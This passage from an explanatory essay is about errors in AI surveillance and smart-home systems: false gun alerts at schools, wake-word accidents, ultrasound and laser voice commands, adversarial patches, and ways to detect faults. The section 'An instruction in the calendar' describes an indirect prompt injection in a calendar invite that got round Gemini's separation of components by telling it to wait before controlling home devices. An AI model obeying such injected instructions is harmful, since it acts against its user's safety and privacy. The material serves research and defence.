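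The district told investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance records. The inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts, and also advised staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, the students accuse the police of unlawful stops and searches, the school officials of inadequate procedures and Omnilert of negligence. They want damages and a ban on such systems in the county until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has ruled on the claims.

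### Can people filter what the software over-reports?

Omnilert argues that its software is supposed to over-report. It told WMAR-2 News that it sends people "anything that could be a firearm" because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". A year earlier, the county's superintendent had likewise said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the program did what it was supposed to do and that humans then have to verify the alert.

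The reasoning is sound within limits. If five of 1,000 alerts show a gun, and reviewers reject 99% of the harmless pictures and pass 98% of those showing guns, they will forward about ten harmless pictures and five guns. This raises the precision from 0.5% to 33%. Adjusting the alert threshold is unlikely to achieve that without missing many more guns.

The calculation depends on reviewers making different mistakes from the software. They see only images the model has already flagged as guns, and those will often look like guns to a person too. Omnilert said that the Kenwood image closely resembled a gun, and its staff "verified and forwarded" it within seconds. If they review every alert this way, the thousands that reached the county's schools had already passed one human check, and fewer than 1% of them needed the police. The district's own staff, who made the second check, seem to have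 done most of the useful filtering.

Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, had a similar failure in December 2025, when it went into lockdown after ZeroEyes' software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes also has analysts who confirm each detection before notifying the school or the police, but this check "apparently failed", writes Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle. An analyst in a remote centre sees the pose but is unlikely to know who plays in the school band.

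These two cases became news because the filter failed, so they can't show how often it works. Baltimore County's safety staff have presumably cancelled many alerts that never made the news. Jacobs notes that ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy or false positives, and the Florida district gave reporters no figures on confirmed threats. Without counts of the alerts reviewers reject and those they wrongly pass, the 99% and 98% in the calculation are guesses.

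The South Australian trial had no such filter, since its operators never saw the footage. Care staff had to check the alerts in person and could not keep up. At Kenwood the second filter worked, but the alert had also gone to people who weren't responsible for filtering it, which is how the principal was able to forward it after it had been cancelled. Omnilert is right that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but that is difficult to guarantee when an unverified alert is sent to 15 phones.

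Over-reporting also failed to prevent the kind of event meant to justify it. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a 16-year-old student in the cafeteria, wounded another and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert software raised no alert. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the gun was not visible because of where the shooter was, and that the system had not failed to recognise it. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* quotes him and reports on a survivor's lawsuit alleging that Omnilert knew or should have known about such limitations while advertising "unparalleled reliability".

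If Fraser is right, a lower threshold would have made no difference, because the software can't score a gun that its cameras don't show. The company later told Undark more specifically, in *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, that nobody had brandished the weapon in view of "cameras running visual gun detection", and that it now recommends turning detection on for all eligible cameras where feasible. That would close some gaps in coverage, but it would also increase false alerts roughly in line with the number of cameras, giving reviewers more to check.

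Undark reports that hardly any research shows such systems preventing shootings in real schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who has studied their limits, told the magazine that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. Baltimore County's school and police officials showed a council member examples in which, they said, Omnilert's information had helped prevent bad outcomes, but their public statement describes none of them. Because shootings are rare, most alerts are false and the benefit is hard to measure. A district could run the software for decades without a shooting that it might have stopped.

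Human review also takes time. Omnilert's staff wrongly approved the Kenwood picture within seconds. The district's staff judged it correctly but took up to two minutes. One case can't prove that slower reviewers are better, though it's plausible. In Nashville, the student fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so a two-minute review could help only if a camera picked up the gun well before the first shot. Sending police without a review would lead to many more incidents like the one at Kenwood.

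Cancellations don't involve the same trade-off. The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging them automatically in the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone. At Kenwood, the cancellation was 15 minutes old when the officers set out, so a dispatcher with access to that log could have stopped them.

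## Can someone make the system misread a scene on purpose?

The gun detector's mistake at Kenwood High School was an accident. How often such accidents happen depends on the detector's error rate, but someone who wants the system to make a mistake can try to cause one deliberately.

Suppose a security camera fails to detect one intruder in 1,000. A burglar who knows nothing about the camera has a 0.1% chance of getting past it. But a burglar who buys the same model and tries 1,000 outfits and ways of moving in front of it at home has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.999^1,000 = 0.63, if the attempts are independent). If the trick works reliably, the burglar can use it in every building with the same camera. The manufacturer can still truthfully advertise a 99.9% detection rate, because that figure describes intruders who are not trying to fool the camera.

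### Woken by the television

A voice assistant is not quite ambient AI, because it waits for someone to address it, but it has to listen continuously for its wake word. Two teams have measured how often television and other speech wake these devices when nobody has said that word.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, played recordings to 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber and used light sensors to register when each one lit up. These are the results for the English-language speakers, from 12 days' worth of television shows, newscasts and collections of recorded speech:

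| Wake word | Accidental activations | Hours of audio per activation |
|---|---|---|
| (Hey) Cortana | 197 | 1.5 |
| Alexa | 99 | 2.9 |
| Computer | 77 | 3.7 |
| Amazon | 57 | 5.1 |
| Echo | 43 | 6.7 |
| OK/Hey Google | 16 | 18 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 36 |

The words "a city" woke Siri, "OK, cool" woke Google's assistant, and a car horn in *The Simpsons* woke Alexa. In the Amazon Echo that the researchers took apart, a small model on the device gives each sound a score, and a score above 0.57 starts a recording. A larger model in Amazon's cloud then checks for the wake word and stops the recording if it doesn't find it. The other major manufacturers use similar checks, but these let through about half of the accidental activations, depending on the wake word. Microsoft's check let through only 8 of 197.

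For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of Netflix shows to seven smart speakers and found up to 0.95 accidental activations an hour. On some devices, one in ten activations lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to record part of a private conversation. Speakers sold in 2026 run different software, so the rates may have changed a good deal.

Most of the activations that Dubois and colleagues found occurred in fewer than a quarter of repeat plays. But about a fifth of those on Google's speaker occurred in more than three-quarters, and an attacker can collect these reliable ones. Schönherr and colleagues automated the search. Their software used a pronouncing dictionary to find words that sound like a wake word, and a synthetic voice to read them aloud. It found false triggers for every speaker they tested.

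Amazon has a defence against accidental activation. When someone on live television says "Alexa", many devices report the same sound at once, and Amazon tells them to stop responding. This works because a broadcast reaches thousands of homes at the same moment, so it would not help against somebody who targets a single home.

### Ultrasound and lasers

People in the room can hear a phrase that sounds like a wake word, but in *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang and colleagues sent commands that nobody could hear. They varied the strength of an ultrasound signal in the pattern of a spoken command. Microphone circuits distort the signal slightly, which creates a copy of the command at ordinary speech frequencies, and the recognition software treats that copy as a voice.

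The method worked on assistants including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. Zhang and colleagues used it to start a video call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and manipulate the navigation system of an Audi. Its weakness was its short range. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) reports a range of between 2 and 175 centimetres. A stronger transmitter produces audible sound, which gives the attacker away. Another team reached about 7.6 metres with an array of 61 loudspeakers, which would be hard to hide.

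Sugawara and colleagues used light instead. The microphones in smart speakers respond to a laser of varying brightness as if it were sound, for reasons the researchers had not fully worked out. They tested 17 devices, mostly speakers but also phones, tablets and a thermostat. A 5-milliwatt laser, no stronger than an ordinary pointer, could control several of the speakers. The longest range was 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. In a more realistic test, they stood in a bell tower at night and sent commands through double glazing to a speaker on a windowsill 75 metres away.

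With a stronger laser, the attack on a Google Home Mini succeeded for 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. Other units of the same model responded the same way without any adjustment, so an attacker could practise at home on a shop-bought speaker.

The attacker does need a clear view of the device and careful aim at its microphone, and a curtain would block the beam. The attack was serious because speakers at the time would unlock a door on command from an unfamiliar voice, although they blocked purchases by one. Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple and other affected companies, and published in November 2019 on a date agreed with them. A software update can make a speaker check commands more strictly, but it cannot change how the microphone responds to light.

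Sensors in devices other than voice assistants can also be manipulated. Sugawara and colleagues cite earlier research in which sound controlled the readings of accelerometers, the type of sensor in the belt-worn fall detectors, and light caused false readings in the drop counter of a hospital infusion pump.

### A square of cardboard

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a printed square, about 40 centimetres across, that hides the person holding it from software that detects people. They targeted YOLOv2, a popular detector that draws a box around each object it finds in a picture. A program placed the square on photographs of people and repeatedly adjusted the square's pixels to lower the detector's score for the presence of an object.

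To see how much the design mattered, they also tried a square of random noise. With the noise in front of them, YOLOv2 still detected 87% of the people it had detected without a square. With the best design, it detected 26%. Covering part of the body, as anybody does when carrying a parcel, therefore cost 13 percentage points, and deliberate design cost another 61. (One of the less effective designs came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.)

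These percentages come from squares that the program added to photographs digitally. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed square and thought it worked quite well, but they did not count how often. The person had to hold it in the right position, and the square's designers needed full access to the detector. The same square worked poorly against detectors with a very different architecture, such as Faster R-CNN. YOLOv2 is a published research model, so there was no supplier to issue a fix.

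Running a different detector offers little protection if the attacker knows which one it is. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes patterns that other researchers designed for Faster R-CNN, including separate ones for the face, arms and legs. Some researchers have printed their patterns on T-shirts, which are less conspicuous than a sheet of cardboard.

Thys and colleagues consider ordinary testing good enough where attacks are unlikely, as in fall detection for elderly people. That is mostly right, since someone who has fallen does not want to hide from the camera. But if the cameras are also meant to detect elder abuse, some of the people they monitor may want to deceive them. A carer would have little need for a printed pattern to do this, because staff soon learn which corners the cameras don't cover.

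### An instruction in the calendar

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Words in an email can therefore influence it much as a request from its user would. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes such an attack on Google's Gemini assistants. The researchers sent a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming meetings. Google had designed the assistant so that the component that reads the calendar could not directly start the one that controls the home. The researchers got around this by instructing Gemini to wait. When the user later thanked it, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

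Nassi and colleagues analysed 14 possible outcomes, most of them digital, such as deleted appointments and leaked emails. They rated 10 as high risk or worse. Opening the windows was one of four they rated critical, because it could let a burglar in or let someone photograph the residents.

The attacker needed a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation. The invitation also had to reach the victim's calendar, which depends on the victim's settings, and the victim had to ask Gemini about it. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and recorded the results on video, so their work shows that the attacks were possible but doesn't measure how often they would succeed.

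The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that detect injected instructions. It said extensive internal testing had validated these measures. The statement described the techniques as "theoretical", although they had already been used to open a window.

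Nassi and colleagues estimate that a combination of five defences would reduce the risk of the window attack from critical to medium, but they did not test this by repeating the attack. Their estimate of its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment, expertise and time an attacker would need. With the defences in place, the average is 1.17, and anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". Nassi and colleagues assume that an attacker would need several months to prepare. If just under a month were enough, the average would be 1.33 and the risk would be high.

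*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) analyses the attacks from the same study as malware that works in stages, much like a conventional computer intrusion. One version streamed video of the victim, and the paper classes it as spyware. In all of these attacks, the instruction arrived through an email, an invitation or a shared document. Many vision-language models can also read a note held up to a camera. In principle, someone could leave a written instruction on the doorstep for a service like Gemini for Home, whose camera descriptions can start household routines. Nassi and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

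### Who would do this outside a laboratory?

All of these deliberate attacks were research demonstrations. Nassi and colleagues say the industry underestimates the risk partly because few such attacks have occurred "in the wild". The accidental activations, by contrast, have affected ordinary users. In 2019, after the press reported that manufacturers' employees were listening to customers' recordings, many companies paused the practice.

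Most burglars would probably find it easier to break in with a crowbar than with a laser and a telephoto lens. But the attacker may be someone the victim knows. Nassi and colleagues give the examples of a spouse, a boss and a former friend, whose invitations would be accepted even by a calendar set to allow only known senders. Such an attack could also be hard to spot afterwards, since the home's log might show only that the assistant had opened a window.

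An attacker could also cause false alarms on purpose. In the South Australian trial, accidental false alarms were enough to make staff pause the system. An intruder who triggered a few dozen in an evening might get the same result, and would then not need to fool the system while breaking in.

### Checking one sensor against another

A false signal often reaches only one sensor, whereas a real event usually affects several. *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes* (Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes Peeves, a system built on this principle. Closing a door changes the air pressure and light in the room and jolts a nearby accelerometer. If the door's own sensor reports that it has closed but the other sensors register nothing, the report is probably false.

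The researchers installed 48 sensors in an office used by four people and collected data on 22 types of event for two weeks. Peeves learned automatically which sensors respond to which events. For 15 of the 22 types, it detected more than 99.9% of false reports without rejecting any real events. A stronger attacker, who could watch the live sensor data and choose when to act, could fake only a few types of event and had to wait a long time for the right moment. The same checks can also expose faults, such as a window blind that acknowledged its commands but was stuck.

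These results come from one office, and Birnbach and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not tamper with the sensors used for the checks. Peeves also deals only with reports of events that did not happen, while a burglar would be more interested in suppressing the report of a real event. *Haunted house*, a later article based on the same kind of office experiment, covers suppressed reports and attackers who can alter sensor data. Ozmen, Song and colleagues then studied how an attacker can evade such checks in *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification*.

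Peeves would not have stopped the calendar attack. The windows really did open, so every sensor in the room would have confirmed it.

Designers also have to decide what happens when sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a motion detector guard a hallway. If the alarm sounds only when both detect a person, an intruder with a printed square has to fool only the camera. If either detection is enough, fooling the camera no longer prevents the alarm, but anyone who can feed a false signal to one sensor can set it off. The choice depends on whether the owner is more worried about burglars or about someone using false alarms to wear down the people who respond.

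Checks between similar sensors are cheaper, but an attacker may be able to fool all the sensors at once. Sugawara and colleagues suggest comparing the several microphones in a speaker, because sound reaches all of them and a narrow laser beam reaches only one. They also point out that an attacker could get around this defence with a modified laser flashlight, which lit up an entire speaker from 10 metres away. For ultrasound, *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes EarArray, a method that relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound.

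### Training on attacks, and asking before acting

Developers can also train software on examples of attacks. Zhang and colleagues showed that a classifier could distinguish their ultrasonic commands from ordinary speech, and Google uses classifiers against injected text. This training helps against attacks that resemble the examples. But an attacker who gets hold of the retrained detector can search for a new pattern that fools it, using the same method that produced the printed square. Injected text is also hard to cover with examples, because many different wordings can make an assistant do the same thing. Methods that flag unfamiliar inputs are vulnerable too, since an attacker can look for an input they won't flag.

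Asking the user to confirm an action can protect them even when the system doesn't recognise the attack. If Gemini has to ask before it opens the windows, the owner can refuse, whoever wrote the instruction. Latif and colleagues propose letting a voice agent act without asking if it is confident enough. That rule gives less protection here, because an attacker will try to produce cases in which the agent is confident and wrong.

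If the system asks for confirmation, the answer has to come through a channel the attacker doesn't control. A spoken "yes" doesn't help if an attacker can use a laser to inject the same word. Spoken PIN codes are only a little better, because someone outside may overhear them, and a smart lock that Sugawara and colleagues tested did not limit wrong guesses. Sugawara and colleagues suggest a simple randomised question, which would defeat an attacker who can't hear the question through the window. A tap on the owner's phone would be harder to fake from outside.

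Every confirmation makes the system more obtrusive. Sugawara and colleagues warn that extra steps put users off, and people who have to approve every change to a lamp will probably start approving everything without reading it. It makes more sense to ask only before actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as unlocking a door or turning off an alarm. For a lamp, a notification and an undo button would be enough. Nassi and colleagues recommend both for assistants in general, along with a countdown that lets the user cancel an action before it happens. They left the countdown out of their risk estimate because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack.

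A fall alarm could ask a woman who has fallen whether she is all right and call her daughter unless she says yes. But if the system accepts any voice, a "yes" from the television could stop the call.

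## Why do errors go unnoticed, and can the system detect them itself?

If a voice on the television stops the call, the daughter's phone stays quiet, just as it does on nights when her mother sleeps well. A quiet phone can mean that nothing happened, that the system missed a fall, or that a sensor stopped working last week. A smoke alarm chirps when its battery runs low, and the noise annoys people until somebody changes the battery. Designers of unobtrusive systems try to remove that kind of annoyance, and they may remove the warning too.

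### Dead sensors and quiet rooms

Sensors fail often enough to matter. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Successful Residential Sensing Deployments*, Hnat, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011) describe how their team at the University of Virginia put more than 1,200 sensors into over 20 homes. For several months, they had more than 500 running at once in about six houses. If a sensor lasts a year on average, 500 of them will produce about 1.4 failures a day. The researchers had only one day without a failure during those months.

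Later papers sometimes quote "one failure a day" without giving the number of sensors. A flat with ten sensors of the same quality would have a failure about every five weeks, which is still frequent for a product that nobody is supposed to think about.

Most of the causes were everyday household events. Guests and cleaners knocked sensors loose, residents unplugged them to use a hairdryer, and a robot vacuum cleaner kept pulling out plugs. Sensors on mains power were 2.3 times as likely to lose power as those on batteries. But in four of the homes over seven months of 2011, more than half of the lost sensor time came from faults in shared equipment that cut off a whole group of sensors at once, such as a crashed program or a broken radio receiver. One failed hard drive caused the loss of 5,590 sensor-days, where a sensor-day is one sensor out of action for one day.

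A thermometer that reports every minute is easy to check, because a gap in its readings means a fault. A motion detector usually transmits only when somebody moves, so silence may mean that it has failed or just that nobody is moving. Hnat and colleagues counted a detector as failed only after 36 hours without a signal. That was reasonable for their research, since people go away for a night, but someone who has fallen may come to harm after an hour on the floor.

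Engineers can shorten the wait by making every sensor send a routine signal, say every ten minutes, whether or not anything has moved. The signals drain the battery faster and show only that the radio works. A detector that somebody has turned to face the wall will keep sending them for years.

Ye, Stevenson and Dobson (2016), in *Detecting Abnormal Events on Binary Sensors in Smart Home Environments*, consider this second kind of fault harder because a dislodged sensor keeps sending plausible values. Their program, CLEAN, compares each event with surrounding events, using the sensors' locations and the objects they are attached to. In a home with one resident, a single bathroom event in the middle of a run of kitchen events is suspicious. The method needs no labelled recordings, so it can work from the first day. Ye and colleagues report that removing suspicious events made activity recognition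 more accurate on four sets of real recordings.

CLEAN assumes that most of the sensors are behaving normally, which is reasonable unless a shared receiver fails. It also treats a sensor that disagrees with the others as likely to be wrong, but sometimes that sensor is the only one to detect a real event, such as a stranger climbing in through the bathroom window.

Small faults in a door sensor can mislead a system. For *Mobile Robots and Autonomic Ambient Assisted Living*, Brady, Sterritt and Wilkie (2015) monitored their own laboratory door for four weeks. As the battery ran down in a sensor that had been in use for eight years, it began to report a single closing three times. Another time, someone stepped outside and shut the door, but the "door closed" message never arrived, so the log still showed the door as open. They did this work because people with dementia had walked out of care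 homes equipped with sensors without anybody noticing, and some had died of exposure or in accidents. In some of those cases the sensor had failed, and in others the resident had learned to remove it or switch it off.

Automatic fault reports can be ignored or missed, as the Virginia team found. They wrote programs that checked for missing data, wrong clocks and implausible averages, and sent an email whenever a check failed. Many of the emails were false alarms or concerned faults that cleared up by themselves, so the researchers began to ignore them. They then set the emails to repeat every ten minutes, but the spam filter caught most of them. Finally, they projected all critical faults onto a wall of the laboratory, where the whole team could see them. That worked until April 8, their paper's submission deadline, after which they stopped using the display and unrepaired faults piled up.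 A family with other things to do is unlikely to be more diligent than these engineers, who had built the system themselves and needed its data.

### Who corrects a system that asks for nothing?

When a phone's keyboard guesses the wrong word, the user corrects it, and the developer gets an example of the mistake along with the right answer. An unobtrusive home system gets hardly any such corrections, because the resident has nothing to press and usually doesn't know what label the software has given her.

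The system receives more corrections for false alarms than for missed falls. If the daughter drives over after an alert and finds her mother asleep, she can mark the alert as false. If the system misses a fall and her mother gets up unaided and never mentions it, nobody records the error. For a resident who falls twice a year and whose detector raises one false alarm a week, a year of checked alerts will contain 52 false ones, about two real ones and no missed falls. A supplier who retrained the model on those alerts alone would teach it to raise fewer alarms, because nothing in the data would penalize it for failing to raise one.

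People also need corrections to judge how far to trust a system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had American psychology students answer 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. For the first four, the chatbot argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. The fifth was the question the student had got right with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

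Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right talked 67% out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Among students who never learned the correct answers, the figures were 38% for the reliable chatbot and 48% for the unreliable one, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment in the series, which used questions the students were unsure of, the figures were 90% and 89%, respectively.

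In that earlier experiment, the students who got no feedback rated the unreliable chatbot as wrong somewhat more often than the reliable one, but they followed its advice just as much. Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and fell only when there was evidence of mistakes.

This advice came from a chatbot instructed to persuade people in conversation, so the percentages can't be used to predict how families treat a sensor on the wall. The dependence on feedback may well carry over, because people probably can't learn a detector's error rate without finding out about its errors. Families do find out about false alarms, so their trust would depend on the number of wasted trips. A detector that missed half of all falls but rarely rang would then seem excellent to them.

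### One wrong guess, several actions

An unnoticed error can also cause others. Suppose the software concludes that a woman who has collapsed on her doormat has gone out. Based on that conclusion, her home turns down the heating, switches off the lights, arms the burglar alarm, starts the vacuum cleaner and pauses the fall alarm.

All five actions depend on the same guess, so if that guess is wrong 2% of the time, they all go wrong together 2% of the time. If each depended on its own independent guess with the same error rate, all five would go wrong together only about three times in a billion. The result also looks convincing, because anyone who checks an app will find a dark, cool house with the alarm set, just as they would if she really were out. Some of the actions also make evidence of the mistake harder to collect, since an ordinary camera in the hall can record little once the lights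 are off.

How much harm follows depends on how much the system does before a person can step in. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* from 695 documented failures of chatbots, coding assistants and other AI agents. They argue that what people can see, stop or undo depends on the agent's set-up as well as its model. In some of the cases, people had stopped supervising because the system still seemed to be working. The study doesn't measure how often home automations go wrong, but its point about set-up applies directly to them. If a system wrongly concludes that someone is out, dimming the lights is a nuisance, but pausing the fall alarm could be fatal.

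### Showing what the system has concluded

Bellotti and Edwards proposed a way to make such errors visible in 2001. In *Intelligibility and Accountability*, they argued that systems that act on what they infer about people must be able to show their users "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about ...". Both worked at the Xerox research center where Weiser had imagined computers that people would stop noticing.

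Their example is a thermostat. No sensor can determine whether a room is too hot, because that depends on the occupant and whether she has just been for a run. So she decides, and the thermostat displays its target temperature. If the display shows a sensible setting and the room is sweltering, she can work out that the air conditioning has broken. If the thermostat were hidden, the machinery might run just as well, but she could not tell a fault from a bad setting.

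Bellotti and Edwards also saw how software design can make this difficult. Programmers like to separate the part that senses and infers from the part that acts, so that they can reuse each one. The program that pauses the fall alarm then receives only the word "out", so it can't show the daughter that "out" was inferred from a closed door and three minutes of silence.

Their essay did not test whether people with such displays catch more errors. Still, the thermostat suggests that a device can be both unobtrusive and intelligible. It interrupts nobody, but anyone who wonders what it is doing can look. A fall alarm could have a small panel that read "Bedroom: last movement 21:40. Sensor checked 03:05. Assumed asleep." The daughter could compare this with what she knows of her mother's habits. But she would have to look at the panel, and she would have little reason to if the system had been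 quiet for a year.

### Why a confidence score is not enough

People don't reliably notice errors, so researchers have tried to make the software detect them. The simplest method is to distrust any label to which the model attaches a low confidence percentage, since the model already produces these percentages.

For that to work, the percentages have to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the readings the model labels with 80% confidence are right. Many neural networks are overconfident, but developers can correct this on familiar data with a method called temperature scaling. They divide all the raw scores by the same number, T, before converting them to percentages, and choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on recordings held back from training. Without scaling, the raw scores 2, 0.5 and −1 become 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. With T = 2, they become 59.0%, 27.9% and 13.2%. The order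 of the labels never changes, so the model gives the same answers with different confidence.

T comes from familiar recordings, so it may not suit unfamiliar ones. In simple models, the confidence can even rise as a signal gets stranger. For example, a model might have learned only that faster downward movement means "fall" and slower means "sitting down". At the speed of a typical fall, the raw score for "fall" leads by 2, which converts to 88% confidence. If a loaded bookshelf comes off the wall at a speed three times as far above the point where the model is undecided, the lead triples to 6. The model then reports a fall with 99.8% confidence, which is higher than its confidence for a typical real fall.

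### Checking whether a reading looks familiar

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input resembles the training data at all, regardless of which label the classifier would choose. Balditsyn and colleagues combined three such tests for activity recognition with phone sensors.

1. **Reconstruction.** They trained a network to fill in missing pieces of a signal. It does this well for the sorts of movement it has practised on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one.
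2. **Distance.** Inside the network, each signal becomes a list of numbers, and similar signals get similar lists. The researchers grouped the training signals into clusters and measured how far a new signal lay from the nearest cluster.
3. **Repeated predictions.** They ran the classifier 100 times on the same signal, switching off a random part of the network each time. If the answers varied a lot, the model was unsure.

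Each test had a threshold set so that only 1% of familiar readings would exceed it. A reading that exceeded any of the three thresholds got a red flag, and the rest got a green one. A flag counted as correct if it was red and the classifier was wrong, or green and the classifier was right.

| Test | New activity | New person | New devices and people | Familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 77.0% | 71.2% | 54.7% | 79.6% |
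| Distance | 70.2% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| Repeated predictions | 20.9% | 73.9% | 39.9% | 80.6% |
| All three | 78.5% | 71.4% | 80.3% | 78.7% |

The column for a new activity is the closest to the case of a seizure in an armchair. The new activity was running, which the researchers had left out of the training data. The classifier had no label for running, so all its predictions were wrong, and the percentages show how much of the running each test flagged. Repeated predictions flagged about a fifth, because the network usually gave the same wrong answer all 100 times, and that consistency looks like confidence. Even together, the three tests failed to flag more than a fifth of the running.

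Each test had a weakness that another partly covered, so it makes sense to combine them, since nobody can know in advance how a home will change. The scores on familiar data are puzzling, however. The classifier was right on more than 95% of those recordings, so a test that never raised a flag would have scored above 95% by the paper's definition. A score of 78.7% implies many mistaken flags, yet only 1% of familiar readings should exceed the thresholds. The table is more useful for comparing the tests than for predicting how well any of them would work in a product.

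Somebody also has to receive the flags. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, describes experiments in a simulated smart home where the software labelled between a few hundred and just over 1,000 readings a day. At 1,000 readings a day, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of them interrupts somebody 50 times a day, or about every 19 minutes between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. To interrupt somebody only once a week, it could wrongly flag no more than one reading in 7,000.

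Designers can reduce false alarms by ignoring isolated flags and waiting for, say, five in a row. This would nearly eliminate false alarms if the detector's mistakes were independent, but they rarely are, because whatever confused it, such as a new fan heater, tends to stay in the room all evening. Waiting also delays the response to a real emergency, and some emergencies, such as a quick fall followed by stillness, may never produce five odd readings in a row.

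### Detecting that the home has changed

A different approach is to look for a lasting change in the whole stream of readings instead of judging each one separately. Holder and colleagues built a program called OTACON that does this.

First, OTACON learns a statistical model of ordinary life in the home from the same recordings as the activity classifier. Second, it computes the "surprisal" of every new reading, −log p(x), where p(x) is the reading's probability under the model. With base-2 logarithms, a reading with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a one-in-a-thousand reading has a surprisal of about 10. Third, a change-point detector tracks the surprisals over time and estimates whether their typical level has shifted and, if so, on which day. A week of slightly odd readings affects this estimate much more than a single odd one. Fourth, when OTACON detects a shift, it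 discards the data from before that day and retrains the classifier on the later data.

To test OTACON, Holder and colleagues took recordings from four CASAS homes, extended them with realistic synthetic data, and inserted a change at a random point between day 30 and day 50 of each 200-day run. They tested eight kinds of change, with 90 runs of each. OTACON's developers did not learn what the eight were until the tests were over. A run counted as a success if OTACON raised no alarm before the change and detected it afterward.

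| Simulated change | Successful runs | Average delay in those runs (days) | Runs with an alarm before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors start working | 17% | 103.0 | 0% |
| Routine drifts by one to ten months | 94% | 13.5 | 3% |
| Another person's data mixed in | 90% | 6.5 | 2% |
| All sensors in one room go dead | 17% | 95.2 | 1% |
| One to three visitors | 91% | 0.9 | 9% |
| Cold makes motion detectors fire at random | 57% | 36.5 | 11% |
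| Resident pretends to go out | 87% | 18.7 | 0% |
| Days speeded up | 22% | 48.2 | 0% |

The low rate of early alarms is the most impressive result. Even the worst figure, 11% over roughly 40 ordinary days, is about one false alarm a year, which almost any family would tolerate. Two standard methods did far worse. One, which looks for a rise in the classifier's errors, raised an early alarm in at least 76% of runs for every kind of change. The other, which compares the readings feature by feature, did so in 9% to 88% of runs. Both needed extra tuning to do even that well. Ordinary days in a home differ so much that a sensitive test keeps raising false alarms.

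When every sensor in the study, living room or bedroom went dead, OTACON detected the failure in one run in six, and then only after about three months. Holder and colleagues regard this as a harmless miss because the classifier lost little accuracy, but it is worrying for a fall alarm. Software can label sleep correctly without any bedroom sensors, since a late hour and silence in the rest of the home are strong clues. A fall alarm needs those sensors to tell whether a woman in the bedroom is asleep or has fallen. Overall accuracy could stay high for months while the bedroom, where she is most likely to need help, had no working sensors.

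The experiment also gave the software information that a real home would not provide. The simulated home reported the software's running accuracy and, after OTACON had detected a change, supplied the correct activity for about half of the readings. With this help, the classifier often recovered its former accuracy and sometimes exceeded it. In a real home, someone would have to ask the resident hundreds of times what she had been doing at a particular moment.

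OTACON also has a different purpose from a fall alarm. Holder and colleagues define novelty as a sudden change that persists, and they treat isolated oddities as a separate problem. A method like this could warn a supplier that a resident has begun to live differently and that the model needs attention. It isn't meant to detect a single collapse, and its delays, which are measured in days, would be too long for an emergency response.

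### Conformal prediction

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction guarantees a maximum error rate, on one condition. It gives a set of labels, such as "fall or sitting down", instead of a single label, and the set contains the right one at least as often as the designer specified in advance.

Suppose the designer accepts a 5% error rate and has 99 labelled readings that the model did not train on, called the calibration cases. For each of these, she calculates a misfit, which is one minus the score that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave "fall" a score of 0.9 and it really was a fall, the misfit is 0.1. She then sorts the 99 misfits from smallest to largest and takes the 95th smallest as her threshold. The general rule, for n cases and an allowed error of α, is to take the misfit at position

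k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

which here is 100 × 0.95 = 95. For a new reading, the system calculates the misfit that each label would have if it were correct, and keeps all the labels at or below the threshold.

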